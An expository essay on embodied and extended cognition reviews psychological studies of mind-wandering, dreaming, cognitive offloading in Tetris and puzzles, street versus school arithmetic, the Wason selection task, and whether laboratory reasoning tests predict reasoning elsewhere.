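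People whose minds have wandered keep pressing the key, though, and readers keep moving their eyes along the lines. In 2010 Erik Reichle and colleagues recorded the eye movements of four people reading Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. When the readers' minds wandered, their eyes stayed longer on each word, and how long they stayed depended less on features of the word, such as how common it was.

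### Dreams

Dreaming is the hardest case for continuity because the sleeper's eyes are closed, most muscles are limp during REM sleep (the stage with the most vivid dreams), and the bedroom has little to do with what happens in the dream. Kiverstein and Rietveld's account of remembering is difficult to extend to dreaming, since dreamers usually believe they are seeing things rather than pretending to see them.

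Even dreams are not completely cut off from the senses. In 1958 William Dement and Edward Wolpert sounded a tone, flashed a light or sprayed cold water on people in REM sleep, then woke them and asked what they had dreamt. The water appeared in 42 per cent of the dreams, the light in 23 per cent and the tone in 9 per cent. Sleepers can occasionally even answer questions. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues reported experiments with 36 people, some of whom became aware that they were dreaming and signalled this with their eyes. The researchers then asked them questions 158 times, and got a correct answer 18 per cent of the time and no answer 60 per cent of the time. One dreamer heard the sum "8 minus 6" and answered with two eye movements from left to right.

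A sleeper who does subtraction on request takes in relevant information and gives a relevant answer, so this part of the dream is online by Wilson's definition. But such exchanges are rare, and the people who manage them have noticed that they are dreaming. In ordinary dreams, a splash of water may change the story, but the streets, rooms and people in it must come from the dreamer, even if the dreamer learned much of this by acting in the world.

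Dreaming is therefore further from online perception than waking imagination is, judged by how much reaches the thinker from outside, but it can be closer judged by eye movements. Stephen LaBerge, Benjamin Baird and Philip Zimbardo reported in 2018 that dreamers who knew they were dreaming could follow a moving thumb in the dream with smooth eye movements, as people do when they watch a real thumb. When the same people were awake and only imagined the thumb, their eyes moved in jumps.

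### One name for several distinctions

Cases of thinking differ in whether the person is getting information from the thing they are thinking about, how much they respond to their surroundings, and whether their systems for perceiving and moving take part.

| | Does the target supply information now? | Does the person respond to the surroundings? | Do systems for perceiving or moving take part? |
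|---|---|---|---|
| Running to a fly ball | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shaping a stone tool | The stone does, but the finished tool does not | Yes | Yes |
| Recalling a picture at a blank screen | No | Yes | The eyes partly repeat their earlier movements |
| Mind-wandering during a dull task | No | Less than usual | Probably, if the person is picturing something |
| Dreaming | No | Very little | Eye movements can resemble those of real seeing |

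The closest thing to a difference in kind is whether the target supplies information to the thinker, and Wilson's definition uses this test. The water in a glass affects the eyes of someone reaching for it, but tomorrow's train does not affect anyone's eyes today. Thinking about an absent thing is partly online when a sign or photograph supplies information about it. The distinction applies separately to each thing a person is thinking about, and one activity can involve several. The toolmaker sees the stone but has to remember or imagine the other things the task involves.

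Responding to one's surroundings is a matter of degree, and the degree can change within seconds. The third question doesn't clearly separate online from offline thinking, at least for thinking about objects, pictures and movements. Nobody has shown that this is also true of working out a proof.

Kiverstein and Rietveld therefore have good reason to say that offline thinking grew out of online thinking and still uses many of the same mechanisms. But it doesn't follow that people can think about an absent thing without anything standing in for it. When the target supplies no information and the surroundings supply very little, as in a dream or a sum done with closed eyes, the person's knowledge of the target has to come from something retained inside them.

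## Do people reason better when they can handle and rearrange things?

The commuter who adds up her journey times with her eyes closed has to keep three numbers in mind, but with a pencil she could write them down. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. To test whether it improves reasoning, researchers give people the same problem with and without the chance to act on it.

### Turning the piece or imagining the turn

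Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, recorded the keystrokes of people playing Tetris. In the game, shapes made of four squares fall down the screen one at a time, and the player turns and shifts them to complete rows. Kirsh and Maglio also wrote a program, RoboTetris, that plays according to the computer model of thinking. It encodes the falling piece and the outline of the pile below, chooses the best place for the piece, works out the keystrokes, and only then moves it.

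A Tetris player who always decided where a piece should go before turning it would turn a shape with four orientations 0, 1, 2 or 3 times equally often, an average of 1.5 turns. Real players turned the pieces more than this, often within about half a second of their appearance and occasionally within a tenth of a second. Kirsh and Maglio doubted that the extra turns were false starts, because a player who turns a piece too far needs up to three more keystrokes to correct it, and even experts regularly made extra turns. They concluded that players turn pieces partly to find things out, as people do with jigsaw pieces.

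Two habits support this. In their version of the game, a piece slides in from the top edge, showing only its lowest part at first. Players turned a half-hidden piece more often when they couldn't tell its shape from the visible part or its column. Turning it revealed the whole piece 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would have. Players also sometimes ran a piece to the side wall and back before dropping it, apparently to count the columns. They did this in only about 1 per cent of drops, but from a height of 19 or 20 squares, compared with an average of 13 to 16.

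Kirsh and Maglio estimated that rotating a shape by a quarter-turn takes as little as 100 milliseconds on the screen and 800 to 1,200 in the mind. The real gap is probably much smaller. The mental figure comes from a pilot study in which three players judged whether two shapes at different angles were the same. Their times rose steadily with the angle, from about 600 to 1,300 milliseconds, and included looking at the shapes and pressing a button. Half a turn therefore added at most 700 milliseconds, and a quarter-turn about half of that. Kirsh and Maglio allow another 200 milliseconds for choosing the key, so a quarter-turn takes roughly 300 milliseconds on the screen and at most 350 in the mind. The physical turn may still be easier, because the player does not have to keep an image in mind.

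They and others also claimed that better players make more of these exploratory moves. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, tested this with 173 games by 59 players, mostly recorded at two tournaments. They counted such moves by five different rules. Under the most lenient rules, the moves became more common as beginners improved and then rarer among strong players. The best players hardly made them under any rule. The moves are hard to identify, since a player who reverses direction may have spotted a better place for the piece. Their version of the game showed each piece whole from the start, so they could not study the early turns.

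The decline among experts makes sense if people offload mental work only when it saves effort. Practice makes the mental work faster, so the extra keystrokes save less effort.

### One probability problem, with and without cards

A head teacher knows that 60 per cent of pupils watch too much television. Of these pupils, 50 per cent wear glasses, and of the rest, 25 per cent do. How likely is it that a pupil with glasses watches too much television?

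Someone working in the head has to do this:

1. Pupils who watch too much and wear glasses: 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30.
2. Pupils who don't watch too much and wear glasses: 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10.
3. All pupils with glasses: 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.
4. The share of them who watch too much: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, or 75 per cent.

Only about 10 to 15 per cent of people typically solve problems in this form. A tempting wrong answer is 50 per cent, which is the chance that a heavy viewer wears glasses.

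Now suppose the person has a pack of 20 cards, each representing one pupil. Twelve have a television on the front and eight have a bicycle, and the back of each card shows a child with or without glasses. The person puts the children with glasses in one pile of eight cards, then turns the pile over and counts six televisions. Six out of eight is 75 per cent, and the person has not had to multiply anything or remember a subtotal.

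In *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Vallée-Tourangeau, Abadie and Vallée-Tourangeau (2015) gave people problems like this with and without cards, but did not teach them a method. The table shows the average share of correct answers in three of their experiments.

| How the problem gave the numbers | What people without cards had | Correct without cards | Correct with cards |
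|---|---|---|---|
| Counts, such as "12 out of every 20 pupils" (90 people) | Pen and paper | 52% | 73% |
| Percentages (90 people) | Pen and paper | 9% | 57% |
| Counts (40 people) | A picture of the cards | 52% | 77% |

The gain in the second row is the largest, but it is the hardest to attribute to handling the cards. People without cards had only percentages, while people with cards also had the same information as counts, which are easier to reason with even on paper. People with cards and percentages did about as well as those in the first row who had counts and no cards, so much of the gain may have come from the information on the cards.

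The experiment in the third row was meant to rule this out by letting both groups see the same cards. Handling the cards still helped, and a questionnaire gave no sign that this was because people found them more absorbing. But the group that saw a picture of the cards had to keep their hands and fingers still on the table and could not point or make notes. The experiment therefore compared handling cards with an unusually restricted way of looking at them.

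Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues also filmed people using the cards. Those who solved the problems spent a larger share of their time rearranging cards, while those who failed spent more time just holding, touching or nudging them. However, the successful people in this analysis were good with numbers and the unsuccessful people were not, so the successful group may have moved the cards more purposefully because they already knew roughly what to do.

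Other attempts to make such problems interactive have gone less well. In *Interactive Instruction in Bayesian Inference*, Khan, Breslav and Hornbaek (2016) improved people's answers to a similar problem about breast-cancer screening with clearer wording, diagrams and explanations, but performance fell when they added interactive features.

### Puzzles with real objects

An insight puzzle leads people to a wrong first idea, and they get stuck until they give it up. One such puzzle asks how to put 17 animals in four pens so that each pen holds an odd number. The pens have to overlap, because four odd numbers always add up to an even number. For example, three pens can hold 5, 5 and 7 animals, and the fourth can go round all three and hold 17.

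Vallée-Tourangeau, Steffensen and colleagues (2016), in *Insight with Hands and Things*, gave some people a tablet to sketch on and others toy animals and materials for building pens. In both experiments, the builders were much more likely to find a solution. Both groups could act on the problem, so the result shows only that building worked better than drawing. This may be because a builder can end up with one pen inside another without planning it.

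Results for other puzzles are mixed. *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and adds two new ones. The table gives the share of people who solved each puzzle.

| Puzzle | Without handling | With handling |
|---|---|---|
| Join short chains into a necklace as cheaply as possible (2009) | 3% | 30% |
| Rearrange a triangle of coins, with any number of answers allowed (2020) | 65% | 68% |
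| The same coin puzzle, with only one answer allowed (2020) | 46% | 70% |
| Make four equal-sided triangles from six equal pencils (2026) | 27% | 33% |

The 3 per cent in the first row is suspiciously low, since 43 per cent of people in another study solved the necklace puzzle without touching anything. Adam Chuderski and colleagues pointed this out, and they think small samples and weak comparison groups explain many of the reported benefits. The two coin results suggest that handling can help people check an idea before they commit to an answer. When people could give any number of answers, they could test an idea by announcing it.

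Chuderski's team gave nine puzzles to 248 young adults, half of whom could handle the objects. Handling them made only one puzzle easier. In that puzzle, people must move two of eight coins so that every coin touches exactly three others, and the solution is to stack some of the coins. People who handled the objects also made worse use of hints. In *Interacting physically with insight problems does not affect problem solving process*, an earlier test with eight puzzles, Jastrzębski, Kucwaj and Chuderski found virtually no difference in how many puzzles people solved or in how sudden and pleasant the solutions felt.

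The pencil puzzle also requires thinking in three dimensions, because the answer is a pyramid with a triangular base. The difference in the table is small enough to be chance. Coins can end up stacked while someone fiddles with them, but six pencils are unlikely to form a pyramid by accident.

Matchstick sums are false equations in Roman numerals that people correct by moving one stick. In III = V + III, the solver takes the upright stick from the plus sign and puts it next to the V, which gives III = VI − III. In 2011 Weller and colleagues reported that people solved the harder sums much more often when they could move real sticks. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* (2026) describes three attempts to reproduce this with 266 students, using sticks, pencils and virtual reality. The attempts showed no clear benefit for most sums.

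This is weaker evidence against handling than it seems, because the students rarely moved anything, even though the experimenters reminded them every 90 seconds to use their hands. In the first experiment, they averaged about half a movement on the easiest sum and eight on one of the hardest. On sums that required changing the plus sign or the form of the equation, people who moved the sticks more did worse. The movement may have distracted them, or they may have moved the sticks more because they were stuck.

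Seeing objects can sometimes help people solve a problem even when they don't handle them. The second new experiment in *Does Physical Interaction with Insight Problems Really Affect the Solution Rate?* used the sum I = II + II. When it was printed as plain lines, 14 of 30 students solved it, compared with 23 of 29 who saw a photograph of real matches. Neither group touched any matches. In the photograph, one match visibly lies across another to make the plus sign, so people could see that the sign could be taken apart. Some benefits that researchers have credited to handling may therefore come from what the objects look like.

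### Hands with nothing to hold

People also move their hands when there is nothing to rearrange. Gordon and Ramani (2021), in *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing*, note that speakers gesture when nobody is watching, and that people blind from birth gesture even to blind listeners. Gesturing therefore probably helps the speaker as well as the listener.

In 2001 Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues tested whether gestures save mental effort. Children and adults solved a mathematics problem, received a list of words or letters to remember, explained their solution, and then recalled the list. They remembered more when they gestured during the explanation. Gesturing seemed to make the explanation easier and so leave more capacity for the list. The effort of keeping one's hands still on request does not seem to explain the difference, because some participants who were free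 to gesture sometimes chose not to, and they also remembered less when they did not gesture.

Later studies by members of the same group supported the result. In 2004 they found that gesturing helped adults remember both letters and visual patterns. In 2012 they found that meaningless hand movements did not help, so the benefit seems to depend on what the gesture expresses. Lars Marstaller and Hana Burianová, working independently of the group, reported in 2013 that only people with a low working-memory capacity remembered less when they did not gesture. Working memory holds a small amount of information while a person uses it. The gesture effect is better supported than the matchstick effect, but it may be limited to people whose memory is already under strain.

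### Lessons that use the body

If movement helps people reason, it might also help them learn. In *The effect of embodied learning on students' learning performance*, Liu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 46 studies that compared lessons involving the body with other lessons. Students in the embodied lessons scored higher by an average of 0.41 standard deviations (Hedges' g), a unit based on how widely scores vary. The size of the effect depended on how much of the body students used.

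| What students moved | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole body | 0.65 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Part of the body, such as the upper half | 0.23 | −0.003 to 0.45 |
| Fingers, or a computer mouse | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.65 puts the average student in the embodied lesson ahead of about 74 per cent of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.22 puts that student ahead of about 59 per cent.

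The rows come from different studies, so the table does not show that moving more causes students to learn more. Whole-body lessons may also have been more novel, more sociable or better equipped. The results range from −0.83 to 4.81, and 17 of the 66 were negative. The estimated spread implies that such lessons would do harm in about a fifth of settings. The six results from term-long experiments average 1.52, which is so large for a teaching method that something else probably contributed.

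The "embodied" lessons also included some that only required students to watch a teacher or an animated figure. The average effect of these more passive lessons was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. When a study tested students more than once, Liu and colleagues used only the first test, so their figures don't measure how much students remembered later.

### When objects get in the way

Realistic objects can distract people from the structure of a problem. In 2009 Nicole McNeil and colleagues gave children word problems about money, and those who also received notes and coins to help them solved fewer. In a second experiment, children with realistic notes and coins made more errors than those with plain ones or none, although a smaller share of their errors came from misunderstanding the problem.

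People can also plan less when things are easy to move. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne reported in 1998 that people solving a sliding-tile puzzle on a computer planned more, and needed fewer moves, when each move took more effort. When trying a move takes almost no effort, people can reach an answer by trial and error without working out why it is right.

People may fail to learn what they offload. Sandra Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) had people copy patterns on a tablet. Those who could easily look back at the original copied the patterns better but remembered them less well in a later surprise test. Knowing about the test in advance did not remove this memory deficit when people chose for themselves how much to offload. When the researchers made people offload as much as possible, however, knowing about the test almost eliminated it. The deficit therefore seems to depend on whether people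 are also trying to learn. The card experiments did not test whether people could still solve such problems without the cards afterwards.

### Why acting helps

Objects can serve as an external memory. With a pile of eight cards for the pupils with glasses, a person doesn't have to remember that number while doing something else. But a picture of the cards also preserves the numbers, so memory alone does not explain why people did better with real cards than with the picture.

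Acting can also produce new cues. Turning a half-hidden Tetris piece reveals its shape, and moving coins may produce a stack that nobody had thought of. This explains why handling helps only with puzzles where the likely movements reveal something useful. It also fits the photograph of matches, which gave people the crucial cue without any movement.

A third explanation is that acting reduces the load on working memory. The gesture experiments are the best evidence for this, because a gesture leaves nothing behind to look at. Cards probably reduce the load too, since people sort them instead of multiplying, and each step takes little thought.

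As with the jigsaw, someone who believes in the computer model can accept all of this. A more radical explanation is that some of the thinking happens in the handling. *Kinenoetic Analysis* proposes that researchers track how the objects change from moment to moment, in order to reveal "the physical genesis of new ideas". Such a record can show that a new arrangement came before the solver announced the idea, but not that the arrangement was part of the thinking. A falling apple may also prompt an idea without being part of the thinking.

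### Is the handling part of the thinking?

Andy Clark and David Chalmers used Tetris to argue for the extended view in 1998, in the same paper as the story of Otto's notebook. They imagined one player who turns the piece in the mind, another who presses a button to turn it on the screen, and a third whose brain implant turns it as fast as the computer does. Most people would accept that the third player is thinking when the implant turns the piece. The button does the same job and differs mainly in being outside the head, so Clark and Chalmers concluded that pressing it should count as part of thinking too. They cited Kirsh and Maglio's estimate that turning a piece is much faster on the screen than in the mind, but their argument does not depend on the exact speeds.

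Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa's objection, that coupling is not constitution, applies to the button and the screen just as it does to Otto's notebook. They require a cognitive process to have states with meaning of their own and the kinds of mechanism that psychologists have found in human thinking. Imagining a turn meets this standard, but on their view the computer's redrawing of a shape does not, because a graphics program works quite differently from human imagery. They allow that a process outside the head could in principle be cognitive, but think that ordinary tools don't carry out such processes.

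Vallée-Tourangeau and colleagues concluded that the actions people perform on objects are "constitutive of successful statistical reasoning". Their experiments cannot establish this, because they show that people reason better with cards than without them, which the embedded view also predicts. On that view, the cards help people reason without being part of the reasoning, just as a hot oven makes a scone rise without being part of the scone.

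A better test would need to distinguish parts from outside influences. The philosopher David Kaplan proposed one in 2012, based on Carl Craver's work on biological mechanisms. Under his test, a thing is part of a process if researchers can change the process by changing the thing, and change the thing by changing the process. The cards pass, because shuffling them would disrupt the person's reasoning, and a different question would lead the person to sort them differently. But the heart also seems to pass, because thinking stops if it stops, and a hard sum can make it beat faster. Few people would call the heart part of the reasoning, so the test seems too broad.

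Experiments can settle narrower questions about where information is and who or what does each step. If researchers took the cards away after the sorting and asked how many children wore glasses, some people would know, but for others the number would have been available only in the pile. Clark would call that pile part of their memory while they were using it, whereas Adams and Aizawa would call it a tool that saved them from remembering.

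Destefano and colleagues add the testable claim that the processes that control thinking treat information in the head and in the world alike, and use whichever takes less time and effort. If they are right, something like Clark and Chalmers's parity principle describes how people choose between remembering and looking. But people can also be equally willing to recall a phone number or ask a friend for it. Clark and Chalmers accept that a friend's memory could be part of someone's mind if the person relied on it as constantly as Otto relies on his notebook, while Adams and Aizawa would still say that the friend was doing the remembering.

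## Do reasoning studies on paper and screen show how people think elsewhere?

In most reasoning experiments, people sit still, read a problem that someone else has chosen, and mark an answer on paper or a screen. They cannot ask for help, change the problem or use objects around them. Critics argue that these experiments measure skill at an unusual task, and that researchers are wrong to report the results as facts about human reasoning.

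This charge contains three separate claims. The first, about transfer, is that people who do badly on the test may do well elsewhere, and the reverse. The second, about mechanism, is that people may work out the answer differently in the two places. The third, about prediction, is that a test score gives no information about what someone will do outside the test. One of these claims can be true when another is false. For example, how well people read letters from an optician's chart helps to predict who will be able to read a road sign, even though reading a chart is very different from driving.

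### Sums in the street and the supermarket

Children who sell coconuts and lemons on the streets of Recife, in north-eastern Brazil, work out prices and change all day. *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools* (Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann, 1985) studied five of them, four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, with one to eight years of schooling. The researchers posed as customers and asked 63 questions during ordinary sales. Within a week, the same interviewers gave the children a formal test of 99 questions based on the street ones, for which they could use pencil and paper.

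The children answered 98.2 per cent of the street questions correctly, 73.7 per cent of the word problems on the test, and 36.8 per cent of the bare sums. The test always came after the street questions, so the children had already met similar problems, which should have helped them on the test.

In the street, one child priced four coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each by starting from 105, the price of three, and adding one more to reach 140. Given 35 × 4 on paper, the same child multiplied 5 by 4, carried the 2, added it to the 3 before multiplying by 4 instead of after, and wrote 200. The child had been adding up coconuts in the street but was trying to follow a half-remembered routine on paper, and nothing about the answer of 200 showed that it was wrong.

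The anthropologist Jean Lave (1985), in her *Introduction* to a group of studies of everyday problem-solving, reported a similar gap among adults.

| People | Correct in the everyday setting | Correct on school-like tests |
|---|---|---|
| Grocery shoppers in California | 98% | 59% |
| Market sellers in Brazil | 99% | 74% |
| Workers loading orders at a Baltimore dairy | No errors observed | 64% |

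The Brazilian row comes from earlier reports by Carraher and colleagues. Its 74 per cent matches the score they reported for word problems, not the much lower one for bare sums.

Lave explains the high scores partly by how people do everyday sums. They often make mistakes at first, but they notice and correct them before acting. They also change the problem to suit themselves. The dairy workers counted in cases, and tailors in Liberia measured cloth in "trousers' worth", a unit of a yard and a quarter. A tailor with an order for four pairs can think "four" without multiplying by one and a quarter.

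Her larger complaint is that psychologists decide in advance on a correct, all-purpose procedure and then record how far people fall short of it. The shoppers had absorbed the same attitude and apologised for not doing "real math", although their own methods rarely failed.

The everyday scores are flattering because the shoppers could skip any comparison that looked hard, which a person taking a test cannot do. They usually narrowed their choice to two items on grounds such as quality, and used arithmetic only to settle or justify the final step. Lave could rightly reply that choosing the problem is part of reasoning, and that tests leave it out. But if the everyday scores also reflect that choice, the difference between 98 and 59 per cent does not show how much worse people calculate at a desk.

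In *School mathematics and its everyday other* (2008), Greiffenhagen and Sharrock re-examined four case studies from Lave's book *Cognition in Practice*. They credit this research with correcting theories that were too simple, but they doubt that the cases demonstrate two different kinds of mathematics, one for school and one for everyday life. They think some of the proposed alternatives just reverse the old theories.

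### Market children and school children

Five children are too few to settle much. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (2025), Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, and 471 children from nearby schools with no selling experience.

In Kolkata, undercover researchers bought awkward quantities of goods from 201 working children. They might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out the two prices, 16 and 21 rupees, add them, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In each of three such sales, at least 95 per cent of the children were right by the second try, mostly without using paper.

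The same children then took a standard Indian arithmetic test. Only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a single digit, although just 13 per cent had left school before the end of the year in which pupils learn to do this. Only 3 per cent succeeded when the researchers read out a similar division, so the written format was not the main obstacle.

In Delhi, the researchers compared working children with school children on several tasks. The last two rows below come from one study of 400 working children and 200 school children. The other rows come from a later study of different children.

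| Task | Working children | School children |
|---|---|---|
| Working out a sale (a real one for working children, a timed pretend market without paper for school children) | 85% | 10% |
| Word problem about a boy who buys two vegetables with 200 rupees, without paper | 36% | 1% |
| Abstract subtraction and division, read aloud, with paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Written division of a three-digit number | 15% | 56% |
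| Imaginary sales, with paper and no time limit | 76% | 96% |

Arithmetic skills did not transfer in either direction. Most of the working children could not divide on the school test, though they routinely handled complicated sales correctly. The school children did far better on written division but could barely calculate in the market. Each setting tests only one thing a child can do, so neither is a true measure of the child's arithmetic.

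The researchers tested several mundane explanations. Paying for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group. Steps to put the working children at ease lowered the stress they reported but did not improve their subtraction. However, the school children were on average a full grade ahead, and the researchers had not randomly assigned children to markets or classrooms.

The last row of the table also weakens the claim that school learning is useless outside school. The school children solved nearly all the imaginary sales when they had paper and as much time as they liked. They filled their sheets with an average of about 100 numbers, and some turned multiplication into long rows of tally marks, which would be too slow with a customer waiting. When the researchers read out additions and multiplications to working children, the children got 72 per cent right if the numbers referred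 to something concrete and 64 per cent if they did not. This difference is much smaller than the contrast between market and classroom suggests.

Going to school while working did not connect the two skills. Working children who still attended school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the word problem about the vegetables. Abhijit Banerjee told MIT News that they underperform "despite being extraordinarily good at mental math". Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning* found more overlap among young candy sellers in Brazil. Sellers who went to school used some of their street methods on school problems, and some limited parts of school mathematics in their trade.

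These results support the critics on transfer, but they are weak evidence that the body made the difference. The market children did their sums in their heads while the school children wrote theirs down, so by that measure the market sums were more detached from the surroundings. The Delhi sellers also solved 96 per cent of imaginary sales when the goods and prices were their own. Knowing what the numbers were about helped them, as did years of practice at one kind of calculation.

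### Different routes to the same answer

The results on mechanism are less dramatic than those on transfer. In *Revisiting Mathematics in and out of School*, Carraher and Schliemann recall that they were at first tempted to say their street research had found a "different mathematics". They later saw street and school arithmetic as more closely related.

Their example is 253 − 58. A school pupil writes the numbers in columns, starts from the right and borrows. A street vendor might split 58 into 53 and 5, subtract 53 from 253 to get 200, then subtract 5 to get 195. The vendor chooses this split to reach a round number, which is easier to hold in mind. Both methods work because subtracting a number's parts one after another gives the same result as subtracting the whole number.

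The Delhi sellers used similar shortcuts. To work out 11 × 43, a child seller might take ten 43s and add one more. School methods also rely on tens, but Banerjee and colleagues found that the sellers had not mastered those methods and that the school children rarely used the shortcut.

Carraher and Schliemann think the vendors used a number system of their own, in which 200 is two hundreds, with no tens or units to remember. Simulation theorists might expect the vendors to picture the coconuts and coins instead, but Carraher and Schliemann think this unlikely, because images of objects would not let someone keep track of exact amounts. In this respect, street arithmetic looks more like computation over inner symbols than like mentally re-enacting the handling of money.

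The vendors' methods also have limits that don't show up in the market. Someone can price three items at 50 cruzeiros each by adding 50 three times without ever noticing that 50 items at 3 cruzeiros each cost the same. Carraher and Schliemann therefore reject the idea that schools should imitate markets. Mathematics also requires people to work on written expressions without translating each step back into the things they stand for.

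### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a reasoning puzzle that shows how much the wording of a paper test can matter. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Which cards must someone turn over to find out whether the rule is true?

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 4 is irrelevant because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4.

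In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave Florida students a version in which a police officer checks whether people are obeying the drinking law. The cards read "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "16 years of age" and "22 years of age", and the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 19. Most students saw that they had to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. In 1985 Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak used a rule with no familiar content, but worded it as a condition for permission.

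| Rule | Share choosing the right cards |
|---|---|
| Vowels and even numbers (128 people in four early experiments) | 4% |
| Beer and age (40 students, 1982) | 73% |
| An abstract rule, given to the same 40 students | 0% |
| "If one is to take action A, one must first satisfy precondition P" (1985) | 61% |
| A comparable rule about cards (1985) | 19% |

Participants did the same thing physically in every version, without handling a glass or looking at an identity card, yet the share of correct answers ranged from none to nearly three-quarters. Researchers who compared the letter puzzle at a desk with reasoning in a real bar would have found a large difference, and might have credited it to being in the bar.

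Psychologists have explained the effect in several ways. Griggs and Cox thought the content reminded students of cases they knew. Cheng and Holyoak thought people learn general rules for permissions and obligations, which explains how a rule with no content could help. Leda Cosmides argued in 1989 that the mind has a specialised ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its condition. She told students about an imaginary tribe in which only tattooed men may eat cassava root. About three-quarters of them picked the cards that would reveal a cheat, far more than when the story presented the same rule as a description. When she reversed the rule, most people still picked those cards, although they were now logically wrong.

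People also do well on rules about safety, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where nobody is being cheated. This is evidence that cheat detection isn't the whole explanation, though its defenders can add a separate ability for dealing with hazards. In 1995, Dan Sperber and colleagues produced high scores with ordinary descriptive rules by telling stories that made exceptions worth looking for. They concluded that people mostly follow their sense of what is relevant, and that the puzzle is a poor test of logic.

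Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater (1994) went further and argued that the usual wrong answer is sensible. Suppose someone wants to know whether a rare mushroom makes people ill. They could usefully ask people who ate it whether they fell ill, and ask ill people whether they ate it. These questions correspond to choosing the A and the 4. Asking healthy people would usually reveal little, since hardly anyone eats the mushroom. If Oaksford and Chater are right, the laboratory puzzle does show how people reason elsewhere, and researchers were wrong to score the usual answer as a mistake.

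The beer version may work because students re-run scenes from bars, as a simulation theorist could say, but the rule about action A and precondition P gives them no scene to re-run. Whatever the explanation, psychologists used paper puzzles to find the effect and narrow down its causes.

### What artificial experiments are for

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended such research in an article called *In Defense of External Invalidity*. He pointed out that many experiments are designed to test a theory's predictions or to show that something can happen at all, not to estimate how people behave in ordinary life.

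His best-known example is Harry Harlow's work with baby monkeys. Harlow gave them two artificial mothers, one of bare wire that supplied milk and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth one. This contradicted a theory of the day that infants become attached to their mothers because their mothers feed them, which implied that the monkeys would prefer the wire mother. The experiment could test that theory even though wild monkeys never face such a choice, because Harlow was not estimating how monkeys behave in the wild.

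On Mook's view, Wason's puzzle is good evidence against the theory that people apply logical rules to any sentence of the right form, because that theory predicts success whatever is written on the cards, but it is bad evidence that only 4 per cent of people can reason logically. Mook recognised that his defence does not cover every study. A researcher who wants to know how many shoppers can compare prices, for example, needs a sample of real shoppers and real prices.

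Paper tests have a respectable record of predicting later performance. In a 2007 study by Ian Deary and colleagues of more than 70,000 English children, general ability measured by reasoning tests at 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall achievement in national school examinations at 16. But those examinations were also largely written, so the result mostly shows that paper tests predict performance on other paper tests.

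Performance at work is a stricter test. An influential 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated the correlation between general ability tests and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that the usual statistical corrections had inflated such figures, and estimated 0.31. That would account for about a tenth of the variation in workers' performance, which is enough to help an employer choose among hundreds of applicants but too little to judge one person reliably.

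Scores on tests of reasoning errors are also related to how people fare in everyday life. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues gave 360 people a set of decision problems, including ones that tempt people to keep putting money into something that is failing. Those who did better reported fewer bad outcomes in their own lives, even after the researchers controlled for general ability and social background. The link was modest, and the outcomes were self-reported.

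Differences between conditions in the laboratory can also hold outside it, even when the absolute scores do not. Gregory Mitchell (2012) collected 217 pairs of average effects, each with one from laboratory studies and one from field studies of the same question, and found that they correlated at 0.64. Large laboratory effects carried over more reliably than small ones, and effects from social psychology most often reversed direction in the field. The small bodily effects that failed to replicate are unlikely to be a good guide to thinking elsewhere, since they were unstable even in the laboratory.

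### Goldinger's challenge

Some psychologists respond by asking what embodied theories can explain about existing laboratory findings. Goldinger, Papesh and colleagues (2016), in *The poverty of embodied cognition*, went through nine classic results and listed twenty more. For each, they asked whether it helps to know that the body and surroundings influence thinking, or that thinking may not need representations.

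One of the nine is Saul Sternberg's 1966 experiment on short-term memory. People memorised up to six digits, then saw another digit and said whether it had been in the set. Each extra digit added about 40 milliseconds to the response time, whether the answer was yes or no. People seemed to run through the whole list, even after finding a match. The scan is too fast to be a simulated action, and nothing in the surroundings would explain it.

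Rob Jenkins and colleagues gave people in Britain 40 photographs of faces and asked them to make one pile for each person shown. The photographs were of only two people, both Dutch celebrities, but the British participants made a median of 7.5 piles. Nearly all the Dutch participants made two. Both groups saw the same pictures and had the same kinds of bodies, but the Dutch participants remembered the celebrities from before the study.

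Goldinger and colleagues also use examples from everyday life. In one, a young woman walking her dog remembers a meeting, thinks about a present for her mother, and notices that a sandwich wrapper is no longer on the path. A missing wrapper reflects no light, so she can notice its absence only by remembering it. They concede that visual control explains much of how fielders catch fly balls, and that mental rotation draws on the movement system. But they add that someone trying to catch his own Frisbee when several are in the air also needs to remember which is his.

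Goldinger and colleagues also use an imagined example to explain how they think embodied cognition has grown. In it, researchers discover that emotions affect many kinds of thinking and conclude that all thinking is rooted in emotion. Supporting experiments pile up. Opponents have to show cases where emotion makes no difference, and journals rarely publish such results.

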